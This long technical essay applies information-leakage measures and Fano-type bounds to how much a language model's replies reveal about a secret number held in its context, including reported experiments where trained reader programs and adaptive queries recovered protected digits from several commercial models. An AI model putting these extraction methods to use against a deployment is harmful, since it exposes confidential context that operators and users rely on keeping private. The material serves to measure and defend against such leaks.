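Σ_y max_u Σₓ p(x) p(u | x) p(y | x)

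Replacing each p(y | x) with the largest entry in its column can only increase this sum. The column maximum no longer depends on x, so it comes out of the inner sum, and what remains inside is p(u). Hence

chance of guessing U after the answers ≤ 2^L × chance of guessing U before them

With a maximal leakage of 3 bits, a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right can rise to at most eight in a million. The same limit gives no protection to a property that the user could already guess half the time. Issa and colleagues also show that the chance of guessing right can increase by at most 1 − 2^(−L), where L is the maximal leakage in bits.

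The factor 2^L is an upper limit that some U always reaches. In the example of the two replies about the colleague, the largest entry in each column is 0.9, so the maximal leakage is log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, even though the replies do not help anyone guess the city. Suppose the company has nine equally likely offices in London and one in Paris, and the user wants to guess the office. Each office has a prior probability of 10%. If the user guesses the Paris office after the first reply and one of the London offices after the second, the guess is right 18% of the time, 1.8 times as often as without a reply. The general proof likewise splits the likelier values of the secret into pieces until no piece is more probable than the least likely value.

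For a yes-or-no answer with error rate p, where p is at most one half, the largest entry in each column is 1 − p. The maximal leakage is therefore

L = log₂( 2(1 − p) )

Maximal leakage is 1 bit for an answer that is always right and 0 for a coin toss. At an error rate of 20% it is 0.68 bits, compared with 0.28 bits of mutual information. At 49% it is 0.029 bits, about a hundred times the mutual information. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never below mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it. If the secret and the answer are real numbers that jointly follow a bell curve, maximal leakage is infinite unless the two are independent.

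The limit also holds if the user makes several guesses, accepts a near miss, or chooses what to guess after reading the answer. It holds for every non-negative gain function too, so the programs above could have multiplied the gain of the user with eight guesses, or of the user who can decline, by at most about 2⁶¹.

### Judging single answers

Maximal leakage still averages over the answers. Issa and colleagues assume that a developer can tolerate a very revealing answer if it is rare enough, but *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that such averages can severely underestimate the risk. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, apply the same idea to one answer at a time. Pointwise maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a particular answer y raises the chance of guessing any property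 of the secret, and it simplifies to

ℓ(X → y) = log₂ maxₓ p(x | y) / p(x)

They compare two channels for a secret with three equally likely values. In the first, value 1 always produces answer a, value 2 produces a or b with equal probability, and value 3 produces b or c with equal probability. In the second, each value produces its own answer with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. Both channels have a maximal leakage L of 1 bit. In the second, every answer also has a pointwise leakage ℓ of 1 bit. In the first, ℓ is 1 bit for a, 0.58 bits for b and 1.58 bits for c, since answer c reveals that the secret is value 3. The average of 2^ℓ over the answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 2^L, so L alone doesn't show that c leaks more than 1 bit.

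In Smith's first program, the pointwise leakage is 64 bits for an output that displays the secret and 0.19 bits for the output 1. In the second program, it is 9 bits for every output.

Leakage can't be measured just by comparing the chance that the best guess is right before and after an answer, because that chance can fall even when the user learns something. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* gives the example of a secret whose three possible values have probabilities 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16. An answer rules out the first value and leaves the other two equally likely. The user now knows that the obvious guess was wrong, but the chance that the best guess is right has fallen from 7/8 to 1/2, so the comparison gives a negative leakage. The paper proposes judging both the old and new guesses by what the user knows after the answer, which gives the old guess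 a probability of 0 and the new one 1/2. Pointwise maximal leakage avoids the problem by using the increase in a value's probability. Each remaining value has gone from 1/16 to 1/2, a factor of 8, so the leakage is 3 bits.

A developer could require every answer's leak to stay within a limit, or allow exceptions with a small total probability δ. The stricter guarantee still holds however the answers are processed, but Saeidian and colleagues found that processing can break the weaker one. For example, a program might give the same label to a rare answer that leaks more than the limit and a common one that leaks exactly the limit. The combined answer can then exceed the limit with a probability greater than δ.

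### Taking the worst prior as well

Pointwise maximal leakage depends on the prior, and different users have different priors. *Leakage capacity* removes this dependence. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, where they also reinterpret an impossibility result about preventing disclosure, define it by comparing the entries within each column of the channel table:

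C = log₂ max p(y | x) / p(y | x′)

The maximum runs over all answers y and all pairs of values x and x′. It equals the largest pointwise leakage that any answer can cause under any prior that gives every value some probability. If a user is almost certain that the secret is x′, the probability of answer y for that user is close to p(y | x′), so seeing y multiplies the probability of x by nearly the whole ratio p(y | x) / p(y | x′).

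A yes-or-no answer with error rate p has a leakage capacity of log₂((1 − p)/p), which is 2 bits at an error rate of 20% and 6.6 bits at 1%. With no errors, the capacity is infinite, because a "yes" would be impossible if the truth were no. The capacity is also infinite whenever an answer can occur for one value of the secret but not for another, as in both of Smith's programs. A high but finite capacity may do little harm in practice. At an error rate of 1%, a "yes" multiplies a one-in-a-million probability by about 99, raising it to only about 1 in 10,000.

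Limiting leakage capacity is the same as requiring local differential privacy, in which each person's data is randomised before anyone collects it. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) treats pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of local differential privacy.

### From the weakest measure to the strictest

The table gives each measure in bits for Smith's two programs and for a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 20% of the time, when all secrets are equally likely beforehand.

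| Measure | First program | Second program | Yes or no, 20% errors | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 | 9 | 0.28 | Whether the bits arrive steadily or in a rare full disclosure |
| Min-entropy leakage | 61 | 9 | 0.68 | Anything that does not improve the best single guess |
| g-leakage | at most 61 | at most 9 | at most 0.68 | Anything the chosen gain function does not reward |
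| Maximal leakage | 61 | 9 | 0.68 | How revealing a rare answer can be |
| Pointwise maximal leakage, worst answer | 64 | 9 | 0.68 | Users with other priors |
| Leakage capacity | infinite | infinite | 2 | How unlikely the worst answer and the worst prior are |

A limit on maximal leakage, or on any measure below it in the table, also limits every measure listed above the one chosen. The first three measures have no fixed order. Mutual information is smaller than min-entropy leakage for the first program but larger for the replies about the colleague. Other measures fall between those in the table. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a family with a parameter α, which gives mutual information at α = 1 and approaches maximal leakage as α grows without limit.

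Mutual information is still useful for describing what a user learns on average, and its chain rule is exact. A developer who wants to prevent a correct guess needs at least a bound on maximal leakage, and also needs a pointwise limit if even one revealing answer would be unacceptable. An assistant that reliably answers questions about the secret cannot have a low leakage capacity.

### Adding up maximal leakage

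Maximal leakage has a composition rule, but it is an inequality. If two answers Y and Z are independent once the secret is known, then

L(X → (Y, Z)) ≤ L(X → Y) + L(X → Z)

The sum can be far higher than the actual leakage. Two independent sources that are each right 80% of the time have a maximal leakage of 0.68 bits apiece, so the rule allows 1.36 bits, but the pair together still leaks only 0.68. When the sources disagree, the user can do no better than a coin toss, so the second answer doesn't make a correct guess more likely. A third source raises the maximal leakage to 0.84 bits, while the rule allows 2.03. Maximal leakage cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of possible secrets, which is 1 bit here because there are two.

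The rule fails without independence, as it did for mutual information. In the example of the two matching coins, each answer alone has a maximal leakage of 0, but together they leak 1 bit.

Issa and colleagues also prove a version that needs no independence:

L(X → (Y, Z)) ≤ L(X → Z) + L(X → Y | Z)

The last term is the maximal leakage of the new answer for a user who already has Z, at whichever earlier answer makes it largest. For the coins it is 1 bit, so the inequality holds. This version also covers adaptive queries. If a developer could prove that no prompt, after any history of replies, leaks more than b bits about the context, then k replies could leak at most kb bits. Twenty replies limited to 0.1 bits each could raise the chance of guessing a PIN at most fourfold, from 0.01% to 0.04%. The outputs that Bhardwaj and colleagues combined leaked far more. If the model drew them independently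 given the PIN, their maximal leakage must have averaged at least about 0.6 bits per output.

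## What an answer gives a user who cannot compute everything

All the measures so far assume a user who draws every conclusion the answers allow, however long the calculation takes. *Tunable Measures for Information Leakage and Applications to Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs* (2018) likewise defines leakage as the gain of an adversary with unlimited computing power, while noting that modern cryptography is designed only to stop adversaries with limited computing power. The assumption does little harm if the secret is a random PIN, which nobody can work out from public sources, but it gives absurd results if the secret follows from public information by a long calculation.

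### A public number and its factors

In 1991, the company RSA began publishing large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged people to factor them. The widely used RSA encryption method depends on the difficulty of this task. One of the numbers, RSA-896, has 270 digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, which Weis found in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to 30 graphics processors running for a year.

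Suppose a model had told a user the smaller factor before then. Let N be the public number, X the smaller factor and Y the answer. Since N has only one pair of prime factors, H(X | N) is 0, and so

I(X; Y | N) = H(X | N) − H(X | N, Y) = 0

The other measures, including the conditional maximal leakage of Issa and colleagues, are also 0, because a user with unlimited computing power would already know X.

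A real user would have gained a great deal. Someone who knows that each prime is 448 bits long can narrow the smaller one to a range that contains about 2⁴³⁶ primes, but needs the 30 GPU-years to find the right one. The user could check the model's answer with one division, without having to trust the model. Hall's *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* describes the same contrast between finding a factor and checking it for RSA-260, a 260-digit number. When an engineer posted one of its factors online in September 2026, anyone could check it with a calculator, although factoring a 250-digit number in 2020 had reportedly taken thousands of computers several months.

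### Information for a given set of predictors

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited user with a set V of predictors that a particular user can run. (V no longer stands for vulnerability here.) A predictor f takes an answer y, or no answer, and gives each value x of the secret a probability, f(x | y) or f(x). With E for the average over secrets and answers, *predictive V-information* is

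H_V(X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(X) ]

H_V(X | Y) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f(X | Y) ]

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

V-information measures how much the answers improve the best score the user can achieve with a function in V. If V contains every possible function, the best predictor is the true posterior, and V-information equals mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the user can always ignore the answers, which keeps V-information from being negative.

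If the secret is whether two fair coin tosses match, an answer that reveals both tosses has 1 bit of mutual information with the secret. But if each of the user's predictors can use only one toss, none can do better than even odds, so the V-information is 0. If someone else compares the tosses and writes down "match" or "no match" for the user, the V-information rises to 1 bit.

Processing an answer can add V-information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot add mutual information. The inequality holds because a predictor f that works on a processed answer g(Y) can be turned into one that works on Y, by applying g first and then f. The set of all functions always contains this combination, but a limited set may not. Processing can therefore add V-information only if it performs a step that the user's own predictors could not include. Xu and colleagues give the example of decryption.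 An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the message's topic, but a language-processing program can usually recognise the topic only from the plain text.

V-information also depends on direction. A user given two primes can find their product with one multiplication, but a user given only the product learns very little about the primes if they cannot factor it.

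When a user's computing power is limited, answers that are independent given the secret can reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone, contrary to the earlier rule. Suppose the secret is a large prime, and each of two answers is the product of that prime and a different random prime of the same size. A user with unlimited computing power can factor the first product, which leaves only 1 bit of uncertainty about which factor is the secret. A user who cannot factor the products learns almost nothing from either one alone. But with both, the same user can find the secret in a fraction of a second, because it is their largest common divisor, which Euclid's algorithm finds without factoring.

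### Estimating V-information from samples

Mutual information is hard to estimate when many different answers are possible, as they are in free text. V-information depends only on how well the best predictor in V performs, and a researcher can look for that predictor by training on examples. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of all predicted probabilities lie between −B and B, an estimate from n samples is off by at most

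4R + 2B √( 2 ln(1/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The term R, called Rademacher complexity, measures how easily the predictors in V can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With B at 10 bits and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.54 bits for 10,000 samples and 0.054 for a million. A richer set of predictors has a larger R, so it needs more samples.

Xu and colleagues tried the measure on videos of digits moving according to fixed rules. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, but V-information with a neural network as the predictor was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

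V-information limits the time to run a predictor but not the time to find it, a gap that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) criticise in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. In the factoring example, a program that prints the factor of RSA-896 is short and fast. If V contains all fast programs, it contains this one, and the answer is again worth 0 bits. To apply V-information to a single fact, a developer has to restrict V to predictors that the user could find.

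### Structure and randomness

Finzi and colleagues instead charge for the length of the program. Given some data and a time limit T, they look for the program P that runs within the limit and minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(data) ]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the best program, |P| is the *epiplexity* of the data and the second term is its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to that observer. If a program contains a prime factor, the factor's digits now count toward |P|.

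A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has low entropy and low epiplexity. A series of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. So does the output of a good pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, their Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, but a fast observer sees close to a million bits of randomness.

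Data can also contain both. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict how a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, would look after 48 updates by a fixed rule. Under one rule the models soon predicted the result perfectly, and under another they made no progress. Under a third they kept improving throughout training, which indicates high epiplexity. To estimate epiplexity roughly, plot the model's prediction error over training and measure the area between that curve and the final error.

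Epiplexity is meant to resolve three apparent paradoxes, in which results about unlimited observers conflict with experience:

- Deterministic calculation cannot add information. Yet AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess without human games, starting from little more than the rules.
- The total information in a dataset does not depend on the order in which someone reads it. Yet two primes followed by their product are easier to predict than the product followed by the primes. Models trained on chess games extracted more structure when the final position came before the moves, and then judged positions more accurately.
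- A model that learns to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated it. Yet the writer of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first, while a reader who predicts the name has to infer it from the clues.

For a user of a language model, the distinction separates a single result from a reusable method. A factor of RSA-896 doesn't help the user factor other numbers, but an explanation of a faster factoring method would help with many. V-information about one chosen secret would miss most of what the user gains from that explanation. But epiplexity is a poor measure of danger because it counts all learnable structure, useful or not. Finzi and colleagues also measured what models learn from data, which may differ from what people learn from answers.

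### What the user could get without the model

The gain from a model's answers has to be measured against what the user could have found or computed without them. If B is everything the user can get from other sources, and V contains the predictors that this user could find and run with the available time and money, the gain is

H_V(X | B) − H_V(X | B, Y)

The first term is the baseline. Before September 2026, a factor of RSA-896 would have given about 436 bits to someone with a laptop, but none to someone who had already factored it. Now that Weis has published the factors, it gives nothing to anyone who can look them up. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about structure. Simulated market crises can teach a risk model a great deal, but the epiplexity of the simulated data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

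A developer cannot cover everyone by planning for the most capable user. Greater computing power lowers both terms, so the gain can rise or fall. For example, an answer that states a prime factor gives the most to the user who cannot factor, but if the factor is the secret and the answer states the product, the user who can factor gains most. The developer usually doesn't know which kind of user is asking, or what that user already believes.

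The baseline also changes as factoring methods improve. On 1 December 2026 the website *Is RSA broken?* estimated that factoring a 2048-bit number, the usual size for RSA keys, would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as much work as factoring RSA-896. At 30 GPU-years for RSA-896, that is about a trillion GPU-years. This estimate assumes the standard factoring method. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two such improvements for 1024-bit keys, neither of which threatens 2048-bit keys.

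If two companies' models would both give the same forbidden answer, and each company includes the other's model in its baseline, each can report a gain of 0. Yet a user without either model might never have found the answer. The calculation correctly measures the effect of withdrawing one model, but not the effect of withdrawing both.

### Limits that lapse

A limit on V-information covers only users whose predictors are in V. Xu and colleagues show how easily it can fail for others with an experiment on removing sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, from data. Developers often remove an attribute by training against a neural network that tries to recover it. On three datasets, the processed data generally resisted the kind of network used in training but revealed more about the attribute to other kinds. Attackers needed a different predictor, but not vastly more computing power.

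Limits that rest on hard mathematical problems can lapse too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and described no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so a user with unlimited computing power could learn no more from the encrypted messages than before. Some real users can now learn more, but others cannot yet do the same because the companies are withholding their methods.

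A user can save a model's answers and analyse them later with better tools, even after the developer has changed the model. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt later. The mutual information between the saved answers and a PIN in the model's context stays fixed, but the V-information can rise towards it as better readers become available.

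Cryptographers respond by leaving a safety margin and preparing replacements. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review reported attacks, examines a new quantum attack in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack targets the type of mathematics behind some of the replacement standards. It needs far too much computation to threaten those standards at present, but the group expects improvements. It recommends using the highest security level each application can support and combining systems based on different mathematics.

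A developer could likewise test answers against stronger readers than today's users have, but would have less reason to trust the result. Cryptographers trust a system because many experts have tried and failed to solve the problem it relies on. Usually no such problem protects a secret in a model's free text, so a better reader may find it where a weaker one failed.

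## How many answers are needed to learn a secret

If each answer reveals only a little about a secret, a user needs many answers to learn it. A developer who can limit the leak per answer could therefore protect the secret by also limiting the number of questions, but has to know how many answers are too many. Mutual information gives a lower bound on the number needed, and this bound holds for every user, even one with unlimited computing power.

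### The Fano bound

Suppose the secret X has K equally likely values, and the user's final guess is wrong with probability ε. How much would someone who sees only the guess still have to learn to know the secret? Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, split this into two questions. The first is whether the guess is right, which has an uncertainty of

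h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

If the guess is wrong, the second question is which of the other K − 1 values is correct, and the answer to that takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Fano's inequality adds the two:

H(X | guess) ≤ h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

The right side is at most 1 + ε log₂ K. Since the secret started with log₂ K bits, the guess must carry at least (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 bits about it, and by the data-processing inequality the answers carry at least as much as the guess. If each answer adds at most I bits to what the earlier ones revealed, k answers carry at most kI bits. Hence

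k ≥ ( (1 − ε) log₂ K − 1 ) / I

With 1,000 possible secrets, a permitted error of 10% and 0.05 bits per answer, the minimum is (0.9 × 9.97 − 1) / 0.05 = 159.4, so the user needs at least 160 answers. Without rounding up to 1 + ε log₂ K, the minimum would be about 170. A larger set of secrets helps the developer little, because a thousandfold increase to a million raises the minimum only to 339. Halving the leak per answer doubles the minimum.

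Scarlett and Cevher also give a version for users who don't need the exact secret. If a shortlist of ten values is good enough, K/10 replaces K, and the minimum in the example falls from 160 to 100.

The bound does not predict how many answers will be enough. If every answer is only about whether a secret number is odd or even, the answers leak at most 1 bit in total, and the user will not find the number however many answers they get.

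For a yes-or-no secret, K is 2 and the formula gives a negative number. Scarlett and Cevher recommend the unrounded inequality in this case, which becomes

k ≥ ( H(X) − h(ε) ) / I

At even odds, H(X) is 1 bit. With 0.05 bits per answer, the user then needs at least 11 answers for an error of 10%. The minimum rises for smaller errors, but never above 20, because there is only one bit to learn.

### A proposed law, and a coin

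Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a simpler rule for attacks on language models:

k ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here I is the largest number of bits that any single query can reveal about the secret. The rule covers every kind of secret and adaptive queries, and it does not depend on the number of possible secrets. For each tenfold reduction in the permitted error, the user needs another 3.32/I answers.

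The law is false as a general theorem. If the secret is the result of a fair coin toss and the model states it truthfully when asked, one answer gives 1 bit and the user knows the result for certain. By the law, a user who accepts an error of ε = 1/1000 would need log₂ 1000 = 9.97 bits, or ten queries, and the number of queries would grow without limit as ε shrank.

The law still fails when answers are slightly noisy. An answer that is wrong one time in a hundred carries 0.919 bits, so the law gives a minimum of 6.64 / 0.919 = 7.2, or eight answers. But a user who believes a single such answer has an error of 1%.

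The mistake is in the last lines of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin start from Fano's inequality, which for a coin is

h(ε) ≥ H(X) − kI

They then replace h(ε) by log₂(1/ε), which is at least as large for any error up to one half. Together these steps give

kI ≥ H(X) − log₂(1/ε)

The proof concludes instead that kI ≥ log₂(1/ε), which omits the entropy of the secret and adds the logarithm when it should subtract it. In the correct version, a smaller permitted error lowers the right side because log₂(1/ε) greatly overestimates the remaining uncertainty. For a coin, the right side is never above zero, so the two steps give no useful lower bound.

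For secrets with K equally likely values, Kaneko and Baldwin also derive the Fano bound, assuming the answers are independent given the secret. They correctly point out that this bound implies the law if K is large enough. With 1,000 possible secrets, the implication holds for permitted errors down to about 0.2%. In that range the law is true but weaker than the Fano bound. In the example with 0.05 bits per answer, the law gives a minimum of 67 answers, and the Fano bound gives 160. For smaller permitted errors the law can fail again, since a single reply that states the secret outright is enough for any ε.

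### Weak evidence about a yes-or-no secret

When answers are unreliable, a user who wants to be surer does have to ask more, and here the law has the right form. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y if the truth is yes, and q(y) its probability if the truth is no. The Hellinger divergence between the two is

Δ = 1 − Σ √( p(y) q(y) )

Δ is 0 if the answers have the same probabilities in both cases, and 1 if no answer can occur in both. The overlap between the two distributions is 1 − Δ. For k independent answers the overlaps multiply, giving (1 − Δ)^k. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the user's chance of error is at most half of that. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with k, and the number of answers needed to reduce it to ε grows with the logarithm of 1/ε.

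Statisticians call this number the sample complexity. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives it as log(1/ε)/Δ, up to a constant factor, when the odds are even and Δ is not too close to 1. At even odds, the mutual information I of a single answer is also within a constant factor of Δ, so replacing Δ with I gives the law of Kaneko and Baldwin, but only up to a constant factor.

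Suppose each answer is right 60% of the time, which gives the user 0.029 bits, and the user wants an error probability of at most one in a thousand. A majority vote then needs 235 answers, calculated by adding up the binomial probabilities. No other way of using the answers does better if the secret's two possible values are equally likely beforehand. The law gives 344, so even here it is not a true minimum, although the ratio of the number actually needed to the law's figure approaches 0.99 as the permitted error shrinks.

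Fano's inequality gives only 35 answers, which is too low. After about 100 answers, the majority is right 98% of the time, so the user already has most of the single bit. The remaining 135 answers add very little information, but they are needed to reduce the error from 2% to 0.1%. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) proves lower and upper limits that differ by a factor of 4, which are 77 and 305 for these answers.

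When yes and no are not equally likely at the start, the number of replies needed also depends on which is less likely. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 1% of replies if the secret is yes and never if it is no. The user begins with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for yes and wants to reduce the chance of a wrong guess to 1 in 10,000. 230 replies are enough, because if the secret were yes, the phrase would have appeared at least once with 90% probability. If no is the 1-in-1,000 possibility instead, the user needs 917 replies to be confident enough that the phrase never appears.

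Pensia and colleagues give a similar example and note that the two counts can differ by a factor of order log(1/ε). They also find that dividing the secret's entropy by the information per reply gives the right order of magnitude if the permitted error is between a hundredth and a quarter of the smaller prior probability. For much smaller errors, Fano's argument underestimates the number of replies needed, as it did for the 60% answers.

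The table compares the two formulas with the number of answers the user really needs.

| Secret and answers | Permitted error | Law | Fano | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, always right | 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Even odds, right 99% of the time | 1% | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Even odds, right 60% of the time | 0.1% | 344 | 35 | 235 |
| "Yes" has probability 0.1%, phrase in 1% of its replies | 0.01% | about 133,000 | 100 | 230 |

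In the last row, each reply carries only 0.0001 bits, mainly because the user is almost certain of the answer beforehand. The signals are weak and independent, but the law is still wrong by a factor of more than 500 because it also requires the user to start near even odds. A developer who relied on it here would allow far too many questions.

### When the user adapts the questions

The proof of the law has a second gap, which can also invalidate careless uses of the Fano bound. Kaneko and Baldwin calculate how much a query leaks to a user who still has the prior. After a few answers, the user has a posterior instead, and the same query may reveal much more.

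If a secret has 100 equally likely values, a truthful answer to "Is it value 17?" has a 1% chance of being "yes", so it gives h(0.01) = 0.08 bits on average. But if earlier answers have left only values 17 and 58, the two are equally likely, and a truthful answer to the same question gives a full bit.

Earlier answers can make a query more or less revealing. If the list of questions is fixed and the answers are independent given the secret, a query on average reveals no more about the secret after earlier answers than it would have at the start. A user who chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers can instead pick a query that has become more revealing each time.

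For example, let the secret be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let a system accept three questions:

- The first asks for toss one, and the answer is wrong 11% of the time.
- The second returns toss two if toss one was heads, and a random result otherwise.
- The third returns toss two if toss one was tails, and a random result otherwise.

Two answers can give a user 1.39 bits, although the proof puts the limit at 1 bit because each question gives 0.5 bits when asked first. The user can ask about toss one and then choose whichever of the other questions fits the answer. That choice is right 89% of the time, so the second answer gives 0.89 bits on top of the first 0.5.

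Scarlett and Cevher give a correct version of the sum for adaptive queries, but they warn that each query's leak must be calculated from the secret's distribution after the user has chosen that query. This distribution may no longer be uniform, even if the prior was. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) makes the same point about statisticians who ask many questions about one dataset and get slightly noisy answers. If earlier answers have left the true result equally likely to be 0 or 1, a noisy answer reveals a fixed amount of information, however many records the dataset has. The paper therefore limits how much one record can affect an answer, instead of relying on mutual information.

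So the limit on the leak must hold for every posterior the user might reach. *Mirage* (2026), a defence against leaks through the response times of language-model servers, has such a limit. Its proof for many queries uses a limit on each protected query that holds for all priors, and the paper notes that a limit that held only at even odds would not be enough.

Counting the possible answers gives one such limit. *Re-Search* (2026), which studies how language models develop ideas in a game of questions and answers, proves that T answers, each chosen from A options, give at most T log₂ A bits of information about the secret. This holds even if the answers are noisy and the questions depend on earlier answers, as long as the questioner knows nothing about the secret beyond what the game has revealed. By this limit, someone who can ask only yes-or-no questions needs at least eight to identify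 one of 1,000 secrets with 90% reliability.

Scarlett and Cevher describe a method that gives a tighter limit for noisy answers. For any prior, the mutual information is at most the largest KL divergence between a row of the channel table and a single reference distribution. For answers that are right 60% of the time, using a fair coin as the reference gives a limit of 0.029 bits. The figure used above for these answers is therefore a valid upper limit for every posterior.

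Safe limits can be very loose. If a user is trying to find which of 100 values is the secret, with a 10% chance of error, and may only ask questions like "Is it value 17?", the limit for all posteriors is 1 bit per answer, and the Fano bound gives a minimum of five questions. The user actually needs 89, because each "no" rules out only one value.

How much a user gains by adapting depends on what else is hidden besides the secret. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) gives an example in which one of N numbered envelopes holds a slip with a secret bit written on it, and every other envelope holds the number of the right one. A user who reads the first slip before choosing the next envelope needs to open at most two, while one who opens them in a fixed order may need to open N − 1. With 1,000 envelopes, the first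 slip gives on average 0.001 bits of information about the secret bit, and the second can give all of it.

They also prove a limit on this advantage. If an adaptive strategy asks at most l questions and draws them from m different ones, a fixed list that contains each of the m questions l times reveals at least as much. If the system answers without randomness, one copy of each is enough. In their example of a hospital table with ten patients, one adaptive strategy with two questions gives 2.45 bits about which row belongs to a certain person, and a fixed list of all three available questions gives 2.92. A developer can test such a system with fixed lists alone. The theorem is of little use for a language model, because the m questions could include any text a user might type.

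The benefit of adapting has a much tighter limit if the only unknown is a yes-or-no secret and every answer is a fresh draw. Kazemi and colleagues show that adapting then reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of about 4 at most, provided the permitted error is no more than a sixteenth of the smaller of the two prior probabilities. This limit doesn't apply to the envelopes because the answers also depend on where the slip is. An assistant with a long context may be closer to the envelopes, since the user can learn a project's name from one reply and ask about it next.

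### Numbers kept in a model's context

In experiments on seven models, Kaneko and Baldwin found that when attackers adapted their queries, the number they needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leak per answer, I. This fits the law and the Fano bound equally well, since both divide by I, so it doesn't test the disputed term, log₂(1/ε). The estimates also measure how much a reply reveals about whether an attack succeeded, while the theorem is about a secret that stays the same throughout.

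Random numbers make a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the exact prior and can check every guess. Fairoze and colleagues, whose experiments with eight commercial models were cited earlier, first asked the models directly for the number they were protecting. None disclosed it in 160 attempts. The researchers then used reader programs, each trained for one model, to try to infer the number from replies to harmless requests.

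The readers recovered every two-digit test number from two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered the whole four-digit number in 82% of tests on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% for blind guessing. Each result comes from about 100 test secrets, so the true four-digit rate could be anywhere from 73% to 88%. Most of the four-digit test numbers were not in the reader's training examples, so the reader had learned more than a list of known cases. By Fano's inequality, a success rate of 82% means the replies carried at least 10.2 of the number's 13.3 bits.

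Adapting the requests to the digits already recovered raised the success rate from 44% to 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An ideal user could never do worse by being free to adapt, because they could still use the fixed requests. The drop therefore reflects the procedure that Fairoze and colleagues used.

We can roughly estimate the leak per reply from the 44% success rate. At that rate, the replies must have carried at least 4.9 bits in total. Fairoze and colleagues collected ten replies to each fixed request for each secret, so a reply carried at least 0.49 bits on average, about ten times the 0.05 bits in the worked example for the Fano bound.

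Longer numbers were harder to recover. With eight digits, the best reader got 41% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance, and did best on the leading digits. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, never exceeded chance with four digits or more.

Fairoze and colleagues use the term "channel entropy" for the score described earlier, which measures how many bits remain uncertain. A perfect reader scores 0, and one that considers all ten digits equally likely scores 3.32 bits per digit. A reader that is confident but wrong can score worse than 3.32 bits.

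Fano's inequality shows how far this score can be from the real uncertainty. For two-digit numbers held by Grok 4, another xAI model, the best reader named 94.5% of the digits correctly. With ten possible digits, an error rate of 5.5% leaves at most h(0.055) + 0.055 × log₂ 9 = 0.48 bits of uncertainty per digit, or 0.96 bits for the number. Yet the lowest score for this model was 5.21 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for a reader with no information. Judged by the score alone, the model would seem to have leaked 1.4 bits, when it had leaked at least 5.7.

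How much a model leaks can also depend on its instructions. Fairoze and colleagues attribute the leak to suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it even where it would turn up by chance. When the context held several numbers, readers could recover only the protected one. On Claude Opus 4.6, replacing a terse instruction with a long and emphatic one raised the share of digits recovered correctly from 5% to 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly under every wording. Across all eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more. This pattern comes mainly from the gap between the models that leaked a lot and those that hardly leaked, and it does not explain the order among those that leaked a lot.

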